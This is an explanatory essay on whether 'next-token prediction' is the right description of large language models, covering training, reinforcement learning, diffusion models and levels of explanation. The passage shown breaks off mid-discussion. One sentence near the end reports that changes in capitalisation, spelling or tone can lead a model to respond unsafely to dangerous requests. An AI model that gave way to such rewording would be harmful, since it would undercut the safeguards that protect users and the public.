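# Is next-token prediction the right level of description for explaining what large language models can do?

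## How a language model produces text, and why the description is disputed

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that takes in text and returns, for every word or word fragment in a fixed list, the probability that it comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on LLMs, and so do the "agents" that write software or search the web for a user. The idea of studying language through prediction is much older. Around 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon had people guess a passage letter by letter to find out how much information English text carries.

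Both critics and engineers call language models "next-token predictors". Some people conclude from this description that a model cannot reason or understand. Others accept the description but reject the conclusion, and a few deny that the description fits current systems at all. Judging between these views requires some knowledge of how a model produces an answer.

### From a prompt to a reply

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word. Most common English words are single tokens, but words in other languages tend to be split into more. In the widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a 12-word German title, including three for *Trägheit* (inertia). Software splits the user's text into tokens and replaces each with its number in a fixed list.

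Each of those numbers selects an embedding, a long list of values (768 or 1,024 in the textbook's example) that represents the token inside the network. The network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes the lists from the layer below, one for each position in the text, combines them with its own stored values, called weights or parameters, and passes the altered lists up. In the transformer, the design behind most current models, a part of each layer called attention carries information from earlier positions to later ones, so the list at the last position comes to depend on the whole text. These changing lists are the network's internal activity. After the top layer, a final step turns the list at the last position into a probability for each token the model could produce, with the probabilities adding up to one.

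Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with the words "So long and thanks for". Their imagined model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33, with the rest spread over less likely words. The model outputs only these probabilities. To produce text, a program picks one token, appends it to the context and runs the model again on the longer context. If it picks "all", the model then gives "the" a probability of 0.77, so the probability of getting "all the" is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The program repeats these steps, leaving earlier tokens unchanged, until it picks a special token that marks the end of the reply.

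The program need not pick the most probable token each time. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that doing so tends to produce formulaic or repetitive text, so developers use a setting called temperature to control how often the program picks less probable tokens.

This loop is the same when the model works as an agent. For example, the context may start with instructions explaining that a line of the form "Search[Front Row]" will trigger a search. When the model outputs such a line, an ordinary program runs the search and adds the result to the context, and the model continues generating from there.

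### Where the probabilities come from

Before training, the weights are random and so the probabilities are useless. Developers improve them by a procedure that CSET sums up as guessing, checking and updating. They run the network on existing text, compare its probabilities at each position with the token that really follows, and adjust the weights. The comparison needs a number, the loss, and *MicroGPT Visualized*, an online guide to a miniature model, gives the recipe: take the probability that the model assigned to the actual next token, take the logarithm, and reverse the sign. For a full-sized model the probability depends on all the tokens that came before:

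loss = −ln P(actual next token | all preceding tokens)

Suppose the text is "Mary had a little lamb" and the network has processed the first four words. If it gives "lamb" a probability of 0.5, the loss at that position is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. If it gives "lamb" a probability of only 0.05, the loss is about 3.0. A probability of 1 would make the loss zero, and each halving of the probability adds about 0.69. An untrained network that spread its probability evenly over 100,000 tokens would have a loss of about 11.5 at every position. The formula uses only the probability of the correct token, but because the probabilities of all tokens sum to one, a higher probability for "lamb" leaves less for the others.

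A method called backpropagation then calculates how to change each weight slightly to lower the loss, and the training program makes those changes. Developers average the loss over many positions and repeat the procedure many times. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a 405-billion-parameter model released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens. This first stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model, which has been trained only to predict text.

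Base models continue text, which is often not what a user wants. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce an example from early work at OpenAI in which the prompt was a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, and the model continued with a request to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. This is a reasonable guess at the next line in a list of exercises.

Two further kinds of training, together called post-training, deal with this. In instruction tuning, developers collect tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions with suitable responses and train the model to predict the responses. This is still next-token prediction, but only the response tokens count in training. In reinforcement learning, the training signal applies to a whole reply. People, or another model standing in for them, judge which of two replies is better, or an automatic check determines whether the answer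 to a mathematics problem is right. The training program then changes the weights to make replies like the better ones more probable. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, described training on checkable results as the major new stage of 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2025). Reasoning models still receive a large amount of training on human preferences too, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. After any mixture of these methods, the model still returns a table of probabilities and produces its reply through the same loop.

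### Parrots, guesses and predictors

The best-known dismissive label for language models, "stochastic parrot", combines randomness with repetition. Bender, Gebru and colleagues introduced it in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), before ChatGPT existed, and warned that people were mistaking fluent output for comprehension. They argued that the models do not understand language and succeed only at tasks that can be done by manipulating linguistic form. This conclusion depends on a view about where meaning comes from.

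Tyler Austin Harper made a related claim in The Atlantic in June 2025. He wrote that language models "produce writing not by thinking but by making statistically informed guesses" about which word is likely to follow (quoted in the blog post *AI and the Man Behind the Curtain*). This sentence describes a procedure and also denies that the procedure is thinking. Harper also claimed that models do not and cannot understand anything.

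Early in 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper replied in The Argument, under the headline *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*. In the text she goes further than the headline and calls Harper's sentence false of systems like ChatGPT. Her main argument is that almost all the intelligent behaviour people observe comes from the work developers do after pretraining. She installed GPT-2, a small base model from 2019, and typed "who was the president in 1880". The model continued as if in the middle of a history book, inventing details about a president who resigned under fire. When she asked for the answer in iambic pentameter, it treated the request as more prose to continue. Current chatbots follow such instructions, and Piper attributes the difference to everything developers do after pretraining.

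One of her readers commented that Harper was right: "All LLMs in all stages of production are next token predictors." On this view, fine-tuning shifts the probabilities, and almost all the information in the finished model was already in the base model. Scott Alexander took this to be the general objection among her commenters, and replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* that the whole dispute confuses levels.

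The commenter has the better case about where the information comes from. Jurafsky and Martin likewise credit pretraining with the knowledge that makes the models useful. They also point out that putting "A:" after a question makes the answer a probable continuation, because the training text contains many question-and-answer lists. A good base model can therefore answer questions, and GPT-2's failure was partly due to its small size, as Piper concedes, and to the form of her prompt. But problem-solving habits also matter. Karpathy reports that models trained on problems with checkable results learn to break problems into intermediate calculations and to go back and forth between approaches, and he attributes these habits to reinforcement learning.

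Piper also asks how a model that can only produce the likeliest next token could write deliberately surprising text on request. The loop already accounts for this, because the request is part of the context and makes surprising words probable. Her example proves less than she wants, though it does show that a model doesn't always fall back on the most common phrase.

The commenter's main point, that every stage leaves a next-token predictor, is true of the output, but it is less clear whether "predictor" is still the right word after reinforcement learning. Garrin McGoldrick, in an article that Downes summarises, compares two chess programs. One returns the move a grandmaster would most probably play. The other returns the move most likely to win, and has learned partly from games it generated itself. Both produce one move at a time, but McGoldrick finds it strange to call the second a next-move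 predictor. Part of the disagreement is therefore about wording, because "next-token predictor" has several senses.

When they discuss ability directly, Piper and the commenter who criticizes her each describe using Claude. Piper says Claude found a screenshot on her computer, read the error message and repaired the game modification that had caused a crash. The commenter says he asked Claude for a major software feature and spent so long on its subtle bugs that he at best broke even. These are single cases and settle little, but they are evidence about performance, and they would be equally strong evidence if nobody knew how the model produced its text.

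### Two claims that travel together

*LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024) distinguishes between "stochastic parrot" and "next-token predictor", two descriptions that often appear together. To call a model a stochastic parrot is to claim that it doesn't know what its strings mean, even though people can interpret them. "Next-token predictor" describes what the system does. Neither claim entails the other. A mechanism that predicts words might, at least in principle, be sensitive to their meaning, and real parrots mimic sounds without predicting words. An argument from prediction to the absence of meaning therefore needs a further premise.

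The description of how models are trained has been closely tied to the dispute over whether they understand from early on. The LessWrong post *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* quotes a co-author of the parrots paper, who explained the metaphor by describing training: the model goes through text piece by piece and receives a reward for correctly predicting the next piece. That is a fair description of pretraining, but whether such training can produce anything that deserves to be called understanding is a separate question.

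Many people accept the description without using it to dismiss LLMs. Jurafsky and Martin tell students that answering a question and following an instruction are "all just predicting tokens", in the same chapter where they explain how much knowledge a model acquires by learning to predict. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan, whom Grzankowski and colleagues quote as a proponent of the description, calls next-token prediction an engineering fact about LLMs and finds it noteworthy that it is enough to solve reasoning problems the model has not seen before. Others infer limits from the description. Boris the Brave (2026), in *Next Token Prediction is a Misleading Term*, complains of hearing that LLMs are next-token predictors and *therefore* cannot do some task, are not really engaged in cognition, or are merely guessing. Both sides agree on how the loop works but disagree about whether such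 limits follow from it.

The dispute has important consequences. Grzankowski and colleagues observe that if everyone were convinced that LLMs only predict tokens, it would be hard to see why LLMs might pose a serious danger, or how anyone could hold them responsible for biased output.

People also dispute how much the description explains. *A.I. Isn't People*, in the newsletter Today in Tabs, rejects the common remark that nobody really understands how language models work. It argues that humanity understands them "perfectly well", since Karpathy has written a complete one in 200 lines of code. That code, *microgpt*, contains the whole algorithm, including the network, the training procedure and the generation loop, and Karpathy describes everything beyond it as efficiency. But it does not contain the values that the weights take on after training. OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 had about 175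 billion weights, according to *Jagged Intelligence* in The Yale Review. A reader can therefore understand every line of the code without knowing whether a particular trained model can translate Welsh.

Grzankowski and colleagues illustrate this with two imagined systems, one trained to answer questions about baseball and one to give baking advice. The first can say who pitched no-hitters in the 1970s but is little help with whisking an egg. Both predict the next token, so calling them "next-token predictors" cannot by itself explain the difference. A defender of the phrase can reply that the training data explain it, which is plausible in this simple case. But that reply relies on something beyond next-token prediction, and it leaves open what each network has learned from its data and how it uses what it has learned.

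The dispute is over which facts about a model's abilities the description "it predicts the next token" explains, and which conclusions about the model it gives good reason to accept.

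## Four things that "next-token prediction" can mean

People use "it predicts the next token" to mean four different things, and whether anything follows from the phrase depends on which one they mean. The first is the output format, in which the model returns a probability for every possible next token. The second is the training objective, which in pretraining is to give high probability to the token that actually came next. The third is the generation procedure, in which a program chooses a token, appends it and runs the model again. The fourth is the computation inside the network that turns the context into probabilities. A system may fit one of these descriptions and not another. For example, diffusion models, in the last column of the table, fill in many positions of a text at once rather than appending one token at a time.

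| "Next-token prediction" as | Base model | Chatbot after post-training | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output format | True | True | Probabilities for many positions at once |
| Training objective | True | True of pretraining and instruction tuning only | Recovering hidden or scrambled tokens |
| Generation procedure | True | True | False, or true only block by block |
| Internal procedure | Open | Open | Open |

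### The output format

GPT, Claude and most other language models are autoregressive, which means that they produce a text from left to right, one token at a time. Multiplying the probabilities from each step gives the probability of the whole text:

p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the tokens and the vertical bar means "given". *Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses this product to define the next-token approach. But the equation is the chain rule of probability, which holds for any source of text.

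Suppose a hat contains ten cards. Five read "good morning", one reads "good news" and four read "bad news". Someone draws a card at random and reads it aloud. The first word is "good" with probability 0.6, and after "good" the second word is "morning" with probability 5/6. The product is 0.5, the share of cards that read "good morning". A second speaker with no cards could choose one word at a time with the same probabilities. A listener who heard only the messages could not tell the two speakers apart, although the first speaker's card fixes the whole message before the first word is spoken.

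The same goes for a person at a keyboard. Given what she has typed so far, each possible next word has some probability, even if nobody could work it out. This is true both of a novelist who settled the ending months ago and of someone typing at random. Since the output format fits sources with every degree of ability, we can't rule out any ability from the format alone.

The chain rule guarantees that the right probabilities exist, but a network of a given size may not be able to compute them with the fixed amount of computation it does for each token. An argument that a model can't multiply two long numbers in a single pass is about the network, and it would apply equally to a network that returned the answer in some other format.

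### The training objective

A base model's only training objective is next-token prediction. Consistent with this, GPT-2 continued Piper's question about the president in 1880 instead of answering it.

Instruction tuning changes the training texts but keeps the same loss, and it uses far less data than pretraining. *LLMs Do Not Predict the Next Word* (Dalvi, 2025) reports that FLAN, an early instruction-tuned model, was pretrained on 2.49 trillion tokens and then tuned on about 250 million, or roughly one ten-thousandth as many.

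With reinforcement learning the objective itself changes. In the version based on human preferences, developers first train a separate reward model to give higher scores to the replies that people preferred. They then adjust the language model to maximise

average reward − β × average of ln(new probability ÷ starting probability)

Both averages run over whole replies that the model itself produces. The second term penalizes the model for moving away from the starting model, meaning the model as it was before this stage, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The starting model has usually been through instruction tuning. The full objective that Dalvi describes also includes some ordinary prediction of pretraining text, and he points out that only this part directly trains the model to predict the next token.

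Without that extra part, the best possible solution has a simple form:

new probability = starting probability × exp(reward ÷ β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one

At the optimum, moving a little probability from one reply to another can bring no gain, so reward − β × ln(new probability ÷ starting probability) must be the same for every reply. Solving for the new probability gives the formula.

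For example, a base model might give three possible replies the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A judge likes only the second, so the rewards are 0, 1 and 0. With β set to 0.5, the second reply's probability is multiplied by exp(2), or about 7.39, and the others by 1. The results are 0.7, 1.48 and 0.1. Dividing each by their total, 2.28, gives new probabilities of about 0.31, 0.65 and 0.04. This compromise scores 0.41 on the objective, whereas leaving the model alone and always giving the rewarded reply would each score about 0.20.

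This formula gives considerable support to people who call the finished model a next-token predictor. Training has only reweighted the replies that the base model already offered. The first reply is still seven times as probable as the third, and a reply with a starting probability of zero would stay at zero. The finished model can even be read as predicting what the base model would write, on condition that a judge approves of it. Suppose the judge approves the second reply every time and each of the others with probability exp(−2), about 0.135. Among the base model's approved replies, the three would occur with frequencies of 0.31, 0.65 and 0.04.

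Their opponents can answer that nobody wrote those approved replies. No existing collection of text needs to contain the second reply 65 per cent of the time after that prompt, and the new model predicts real text less well than the old one. If the base probabilities were accurate, the average loss on real continuations would rise from 0.80 to 1.23. "Only reweighted" also covers very large changes. A reply with a starting probability of one in a million ends up at about 55 per cent if its reward divided by β is 14 and every other reply has a reward of zero. Standard networks never give a token a probability of exactly zero, so under the formula any reply can become likely if its reward is high enough. In practice, training can reward only replies that the model happens to produce, so the starting model matters more than the formula suggests.

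The base model supplies the candidates, but after reinforcement learning their probabilities are no longer forecasts of anything that exists. Downes (2026) describes Garrin McGoldrick's two chess programs, which differ in the same way. If grandmasters usually overlook a winning sacrifice, the program that predicts their moves needs to give it a low probability to be accurate, while the program that looks for the winning move should play it. The second program doesn't predict the next move, though it may predict something else, such as the chance of winning after each move.

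Current language models are closer to a cross between the two programs, because they start as imitators and the penalty keeps them near their starting point. Downes thinks instead that they work like the program that plays to win. In *How reinforcement learning after next-token prediction facilitates learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues attribute recent advances in reasoning mainly to training by prediction followed by reinforcement learning. A commenter on Boris the Brave's article defends the label on similar grounds, saying that people who use it know about reinforcement learning but trace many of the models' weaknesses to the large part that prediction plays in their development.

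### The generation procedure

Nearly all current chatbots produce text through the one-token-at-a-time loop. The speaker who draws a card chooses the whole message at random before saying anything, but in a standard model, chance enters only when the program picks a token. Boris the Brave compares this to driving. A driver can pick a distant city at random and head for it, but a model that writes no reasoning before it answers cannot choose a whole message at random in advance. The chain rule does not capture this difference, because the model can still produce each message with the right frequency.

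Dieleman (2026) writes in *Continuous diffusion language models* that language models are "by and large" autoregressive. Some models build up text in steps in other ways. Nie and colleagues trained LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model, from scratch. For each training text, the program draws a number t between 0 and 1, hides each token with probability t, and trains a transformer to predict the hidden tokens from the visible ones on both sides. To write a reply, the program starts with a row of blanks and has the transformer predict all of them at once. It keeps the predictions with the highest probabilities, blanks out the rest, and repeats until no blanks remain.

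On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects, LLaDA scored 65.9 per cent and Meta's LLaMA3 8B, a standard model of the same size, scored 65.4. On BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, LLaDA scored 49.8 and LLaMA3 scored 57.6. The two models were trained on different data (2.3 trillion tokens for LLaDA and 15 trillion for LLaMA3), so Nie and colleagues also trained their own standard models on LLaDA's data. LLaDA roughly matched these across six tasks as the computing budget grew. They conclude that following instructions and learning from examples in the prompt depend on modelling the distribution of text well, not on modelling it from left to right.

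Later models have narrowed the gap with standard ones without closing it. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) presents iLLaDA, another 8-billion-parameter model trained from scratch. According to The Decoder's *ByteDance's "iLLaDA" is a diffusion language model that keeps up with Qwen2.5*, its base version averages 63.9 over eight tests, against 63.3 for the standard model Qwen2.5 7B. After instruction tuning, it scores 67.1 against Qwen2.5's 77.1. Its developers attribute this gap to the reinforcement learning that Qwen2.5 had received and iLLaDA had not. If they are right, the gap is due more to the training objective than to the order in which the model writes. Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025) scaled diffusion models up to 100 billion parameters in *LLaDA2.0*.

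DiffusionGemma allows a closer comparison because Google DeepMind made it from a finished standard model, Gemma 4 26B, which it retrained to refine blocks of 256 tokens (*DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, 2026). Each block starts as random tokens and takes about 12 passes on average. The finished block joins the context before the next one begins, so a long answer still grows from left to right, one block at a time. For this reason, *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) regards the model as closer to a standard one when an answer runs over several blocks. With the same retrained weights, the model can also generate one token at a time. The table gives scores with written reasoning switched on and includes Mercury 2, a commercial diffusion model that the start-up Inception launched in 2026.

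| Test | DiffusionGemma, by diffusion | DiffusionGemma, left to right | Gemma 4 26B, left to right | Mercury 2, by diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 96.3 | 96.6 | 96.7 | 96.5 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2026) | 69.1 | 84.2 | 88.3 | 91.7 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 73.2 | 79.8 | 82.3 | 75.2 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench v6) | 69.1 | 71.4 | 77.1 | 79.4 |

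The procedure makes almost no difference on school mathematics, but on competition problems the same weights score 15 points higher when generating from left to right. One likely reason is that the network fills each position without access to the tokens it places elsewhere in the same pass. With the ten cards, filling both positions independently would produce "bad morning" one time in five, although none of the cards has that phrase. Later passes can repair such clashes but may not catch all of them.

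These are Google's own measurements. In a smaller comparison, *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential* (2026) also found similar accuracy on school mathematics, with 66 to 73 per cent for DiffusionGemma and 70 per cent for Gemma 4. Both models scored far below Google's figures, which suggests that the test set-up was different, but their scores can still be compared with each other.

Mercury 2 is the strongest diffusion model in Google's comparison, and it beats Gemma 4 on competition mathematics and programming. But Inception has not disclosed Mercury 2's size, so we don't know whether the two models are similar in size. Mercury 2 scores 74 on the science questions, against 90 for Google's Gemini 3 Flash, a standard model built for speed, according to Inception's own figures, reported in The Decoder's *Inception launches Mercury 2, the first diffusion-based language reasoning model*.

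Multi-token prediction is a smaller departure from the usual loop. A lightweight "drafter" proposes several tokens ahead, and the full model checks them together in one pass. The program keeps the tokens the model accepts and discards the rest. In Google's tests, this raised Gemma 4's speed on one chip from 204 to 303 tokens a second. The standard form of the check does not change the probability of any text, so the method reduces the number of passes without changing the quality of the answers or what the model can do.

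The similar scores of diffusion and standard models weaken any argument that a system lacks some ability because it writes one token after another, but they do not show that the order of writing is irrelevant. Besides the gap on competition problems, Nie and colleagues report that LLaDA outperformed OpenAI's GPT-4o, a standard model, at supplying the line of a poem that comes before a given line. Training from left to right gives little practice at that task.

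The two DiffusionGemma columns also don't show where the model's abilities came from, since it inherited them from Gemma 4, which had learned them by next-token prediction. LLaDA is better evidence because it never had that training. But LLaDA is also a transformer that learned to predict tokens from other tokens in human text, so a critic could drop the word "next" and keep almost all of the argument.

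### The internal procedure

People who say that a model is "merely" predicting often mean that it uses a simple internal procedure, such as looking up which words tend to follow which. None of the other three senses supports this claim.

Neither the output format nor the generation procedure determines how the network computes its probabilities. Different computations can return the same probabilities, just as the two speakers produced the same messages by different means. The generation procedure starts only after the network has returned its probabilities.

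The training objective constrains the internal procedure more, but it does not determine it either. Boris the Brave gives the example of a mathematics textbook with the words "Nine plus nine makes". A network could give "eighteen" a high probability because it has stored that sum or because it has learned how to add. If both networks give "eighteen" the same probability, they have the same loss, and backpropagation does not favor either. Their predictions would differ only on sums that neither had seen.

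Under the next-token objective, lowering the loss at the hundredth token also adjusts the computation at the tenth, because later positions draw on the activity at earlier ones. Boris the Brave points out that this favours computations that help with many later tokens, even if they do little for the very next one. Experiments are needed to determine whether a given network has learned such computations.

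*against llm reductionism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also argues that training on next-token prediction profoundly shapes what models write, but that we cannot infer from it how they function. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander supports the point with a comparison to the brain. According to the theory of predictive coding, brains learn by constantly predicting the next sensory input and adjusting their connections when the predictions are wrong. Even if the theory is right, nobody would conclude that a person working through a tax return is only predicting sensations. The comparison shows that inferring how a system functions from how it was trained is a mistake in general, but it gives no reason to think that language models contain anything like human thought.

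Piper would rather describe chatbots as machines for finding the response that will get "the highest approval from their creators". That describes the later stages of training better than "next-token prediction" does, but it still describes an objective, which a network could meet in many ways.

### How well people predict tokens

Skill at predicting the next token differs from skill at writing. Early language models wrote plainly worse prose than people but predicted the next token better. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) showed 60 people passages from the web and asked them to guess each next token, revealing the right answer after every guess. Over 18,530 guesses, people were right 29 per cent of the time. GPT-3 scored 56 per cent on the same text, and even a model with 125 million parameters did better than every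 participant. Practice made little difference. Seven people who made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, ended up between 26 and 32 per cent.

Training scores a model on how well it spreads probability over all tokens, not just on whether it names the most likely one. People can't write down 50,000 probabilities, so in a second experiment Shlegeris and colleagues showed 54 participants two candidate tokens at a time and asked how likely each was to be the real one. The researchers used the answers to estimate the average loss a person would have, which was higher than that of GPT-2-small, a model with 117 million parameters that wrote far less coherently than people do.

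The second result is weaker. Some participants found the scoring hard to understand, and people are often bad at stating probabilities, so the method may make them look worse at prediction than they are. Participants may also have done worse in the guessing game because they were unfamiliar with tokens. When the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap shrank considerably, though they could not tell whether tokens were the cause.

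Shlegeris and colleagues attribute the mismatch to a difference between the tasks. A good predictor has to cover every plausible continuation, including rare names and facts that few readers would know, while a writer needs only one that makes sense. A person typing fits the output format and produces one word after another, much as the generation procedure does. People score badly on the training objective but can still write well, so a low score on it is poor evidence that a system cannot write.

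Better next-token prediction doesn't imply better writing either, since GPT-2-small predicted better than people but wrote worse. But people and language models are very different systems, so this comparison doesn't show how much writing improves with prediction within one family of models.

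## Levels of description and the comparison with transistors

Many people who object to the claim that a language model "only predicts the next token" accept that it is true but say it describes the model at the wrong level. They often compare it to explaining a computer program in terms of transistors, the tiny electronic switches in the chip that runs it.

A level of description is a choice of which entities and quantities to mention when explaining a system. A physicist can describe the air in a room by its temperature or by the speed of every molecule. The speeds determine the temperature, but countless sets of speeds give the same temperature, so the higher-level description leaves out most of the detail. Both descriptions are true. To illustrate the mistake of thinking that one description rules out the other, a commenter on Astral Codex Ten describes someone who argues that Space Invaders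 cannot be a Python game because it is about shooting aliens, not about programming in Python.

### A sorting program at three levels

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr argued that understanding an information-processing system requires answering questions at three levels. The computational level concerns the problem the system solves. The algorithmic level concerns the steps it takes to solve the problem and how it represents the information. The implementation level concerns the physical parts that carry out the steps. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) recounts one of Marr's examples of the computational level, a cash register. The total must not depend on the order in which the cashier enters the items, and addition has this property regardless of how the machine works inside.

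A program that sorts numbers solves the problem of returning any list in ascending order. One algorithm for this, merge sort, treats the list as many lists of one number each and merges them in pairs. To merge two sorted lists, it compares their first numbers, moves the smaller one to a new list, and repeats until both are empty. Single numbers become sorted pairs, pairs become sorted lists of four, and so on. At the implementation level, this is transistors switching on and off.

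A list of eight numbers needs three rounds of merging. Each round moves all eight numbers, which makes 24 moves. For a list of n numbers,

number of moves = n × log₂ n

where log₂ n is the number of times one has to double 1 to reach n. A list of 1,024 numbers takes 10 rounds and 10,240 moves. A list of 1,048,576 numbers, which is 1,024 times as long, takes 20 rounds and about 21 million moves, or 2,048 times as many. On a chip that makes each move in half the time, both runs take half as long, but the ratio stays at 2,048. Real chips depart from this a little, because long lists don't fit in their fastest memory.

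A record of transistor states would show how long one run took on one chip, but not why the run time grows as it does with the length of the list. Someone with the circuit diagram, the program and enough time could calculate the run time for every list length. They would have to start again for a chip with a different layout, and the two calculations would not show why the run time grew by the same ratio on both chips.

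The problem alone doesn't explain the growth either. Insertion sort takes one number at a time and slides it into place among those already in order. It returns the same lists as merge sort, but the number of moves grows with the square of the list's length, so the longer list takes about a million times as many moves as the shorter one.

### Why less detail can explain more

Many kinds of machine can run merge sort, which is why it explains the run time on any chip. Philosophers call this capacity to be run on different machines multiple realisation. Jerry Fodor's *Special Sciences* (1974) applied the idea to economics. A law about monetary exchange covers people paying with banknotes, cheques or strings of shells, although these physically have nothing interesting in common.

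Hilary Putnam gave a simpler case in *Philosophy and Our Mental Life* (1975). A board has a square hole one inch wide and a round hole one inch across. A rigid cubic peg slightly narrower than an inch goes through the square hole but not the round one, because the diagonal of its face is too long. This explanation holds whether the peg is wood or steel. A calculation from the positions of all the atoms might also give the right answer, but it would obscure the facts that matter, the peg's shape and rigidity.

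In *Mental Causation*, Stephen Yablo (1992) proposed a test for how much detail an explanation should include, which philosophers call proportionality. A pigeon that has learned to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet triangle. "Scarlet" is too specific to be the cause, because the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson triangle. "Coloured" is not specific enough, because the pigeon would have ignored a blue one. "Red" is exactly as specific as the effect requires. By this test, the list of transistor states is too specific to explain how merge sort's run time grows, and "it sorts lists" is not specific enough.

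Elliott Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism*, disputed that the higher-level explanation is better. He argued that it covers more cases while the lower-level one explains more about each case, and that the choice depends on what someone wants to know. The result of Yablo's test also depends on the effect being explained. An engineer explaining why a chip overheated during a particular run may be right to mention the transistors. The right level of description therefore depends on what is being explained, and the same must be true of "it predicts the next token".

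### Testing the transistor comparison

Some people compare predicting tokens to switching transistors, and their argument is roughly that a chess program and a spreadsheet both run by switching transistors, so this description can't explain why one of them plays chess. Nobody would conclude from it that computers can't play chess. On this view, "it only predicts tokens" is also true of a language model but doesn't help explain what the model can do.

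A description that fits two systems, such as the baseball and baking models that Grzankowski and colleagues imagined, can't explain a difference between them. But in the comparison with transistors, token prediction is the lowest level of description, while Ku and colleagues place it at the highest, as the problem that training prepares the system to solve.

| Marr's level | Sorting program | Language model, according to Ku and colleagues |
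|---|---|---|
| Computational: what is the problem? | Put a list in order | Next-token prediction, the training objective |
| Algorithmic: what are the steps? | Repeated merging | Representations and procedures that the network has learned |
| Implementation: what carries them out? | Transistors | Artificial neurons and circuits of them |

The two placements come from different senses of "next-token prediction". Ku and colleagues mean the training objective. People who talk about transistors usually seem to mean the generation procedure, which builds a long reply from many small steps, as a program's run is built from many transistor switchings. But to produce the probabilities for a single token, a standard model with 8 billion weights does roughly 8 billion multiplications. The nearest counterpart to a transistor's switching is one of those multiplications, or the switching of a real transistor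 in the chip that performs it.

Other writers agree about the top level but disagree about the levels below it. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, treat logic gates (small groups of transistors) as the physical basis. They place research on a network's circuits at the algorithmic level, while Ku and colleagues place it at the implementation level. Kelly, in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, counts both the transformer design and the hardware as implementation. None of these writers places token prediction at the implementation level.

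Next-token prediction may not even belong at the top level of description, the computational level. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) places symbolic systems such as grammar and logic at that level, because such systems generated the data from which the networks learn. Pretraining sets a model the problem of predicting tokens, but this need not be the best account of the problem the finished model solves in a given conversation. When a user asks for a letter in Welsh, for example, the problem is translation.

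Explaining a language model as a next-token predictor is like explaining a sorting program by saying that it puts lists in order. This comparison is closer than the one with transistors, because a list of transistor states is too detailed rather than too general. Suppose a model continues "Nine plus nine makes" with "eighteen". A next-token predictor trained on other text might have continued differently, so being a predictor is not enough to produce the answer. The exact values of all the weights are enough, but many small changes to them would leave the answer the same. By Yablo's test, calling the model a predictor is therefore too general, and listing its weights is too specific. The explanation lies in between, in whatever the network does with the two nines. Kelly argues that nobody yet has a satisfactory general theory at this middle level.

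The token description is brief and incomplete, so comparing it with a transistor-level description, which is complete but unwieldy, overstates how much it can explain. Someone with a complete account of a chip, its program and its inputs could, given unlimited time, work out everything the program will do. Unlimited time would not help someone who knew only that a network has a low loss, because networks with different internal procedures can have the same loss. A defender of the token description can add the training text and every detail of the training run, which together determine the weights, but then most of the explanation comes from those additions.

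A description at the top level can still be useful. Ku and colleagues compare it with aerodynamics, which limits how any bird can fly but does not determine whether a particular species flaps or soars. They similarly use the training objective to predict some of the errors models make.

Kelly instead compares describing a language model by its training objective to describing a river as "just gravity acting on water". The comparison correctly presents the objective as the pressure that formed the system, and it explains why a true description can leave out the resulting structure. But gravity still pulls on the water, whereas nothing computes the loss while a finished model answers a question.

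A transistor is also a part of a computer, whereas token prediction is something the whole network does, or did during training. Researchers therefore can't remove token prediction from a language model to see which abilities remain, the way an engineer can remove a transistor to see what stops working.

Finally, the comparison makes a model's higher levels look easier to find than they are. A programmer can ignore transistors because engineers designed each layer of a computer to behave predictably for the layer above. Nobody designed such layers in a neural network, and Ku and colleagues point out that its algorithms come from training and have no obvious location. Higher-level descriptions of a model are also less reliable than those of a conventional program. Merge sort works the same way whatever the numbers stand for, but Griffiths and colleagues report that a change in capitalisation,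 spelling or tone can lead a model to respond unsafely to a dangerous request. The description "it refuses dangerous requests" leaves out these details, so it is wrong when they change the response.

Networks may still have useful higher levels of description. Nobody designed the levels of an animal's body either, yet biologists can explain a heart as a pump. But a programmer can look up how the levels of a computer fit together, while a researcher who proposes a higher-level description of a network has to find evidence for it.

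### Searching a chip for its higher levels

Finding that evidence can be hard even with complete access to the parts. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They simulated all 3,510 transistors of the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip that ran early Apple and Atari machines. Engineers know how this chip works, so the researchers could check what standard neuroscience methods would reveal about it. They studied the chip's behaviour as it started three video games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

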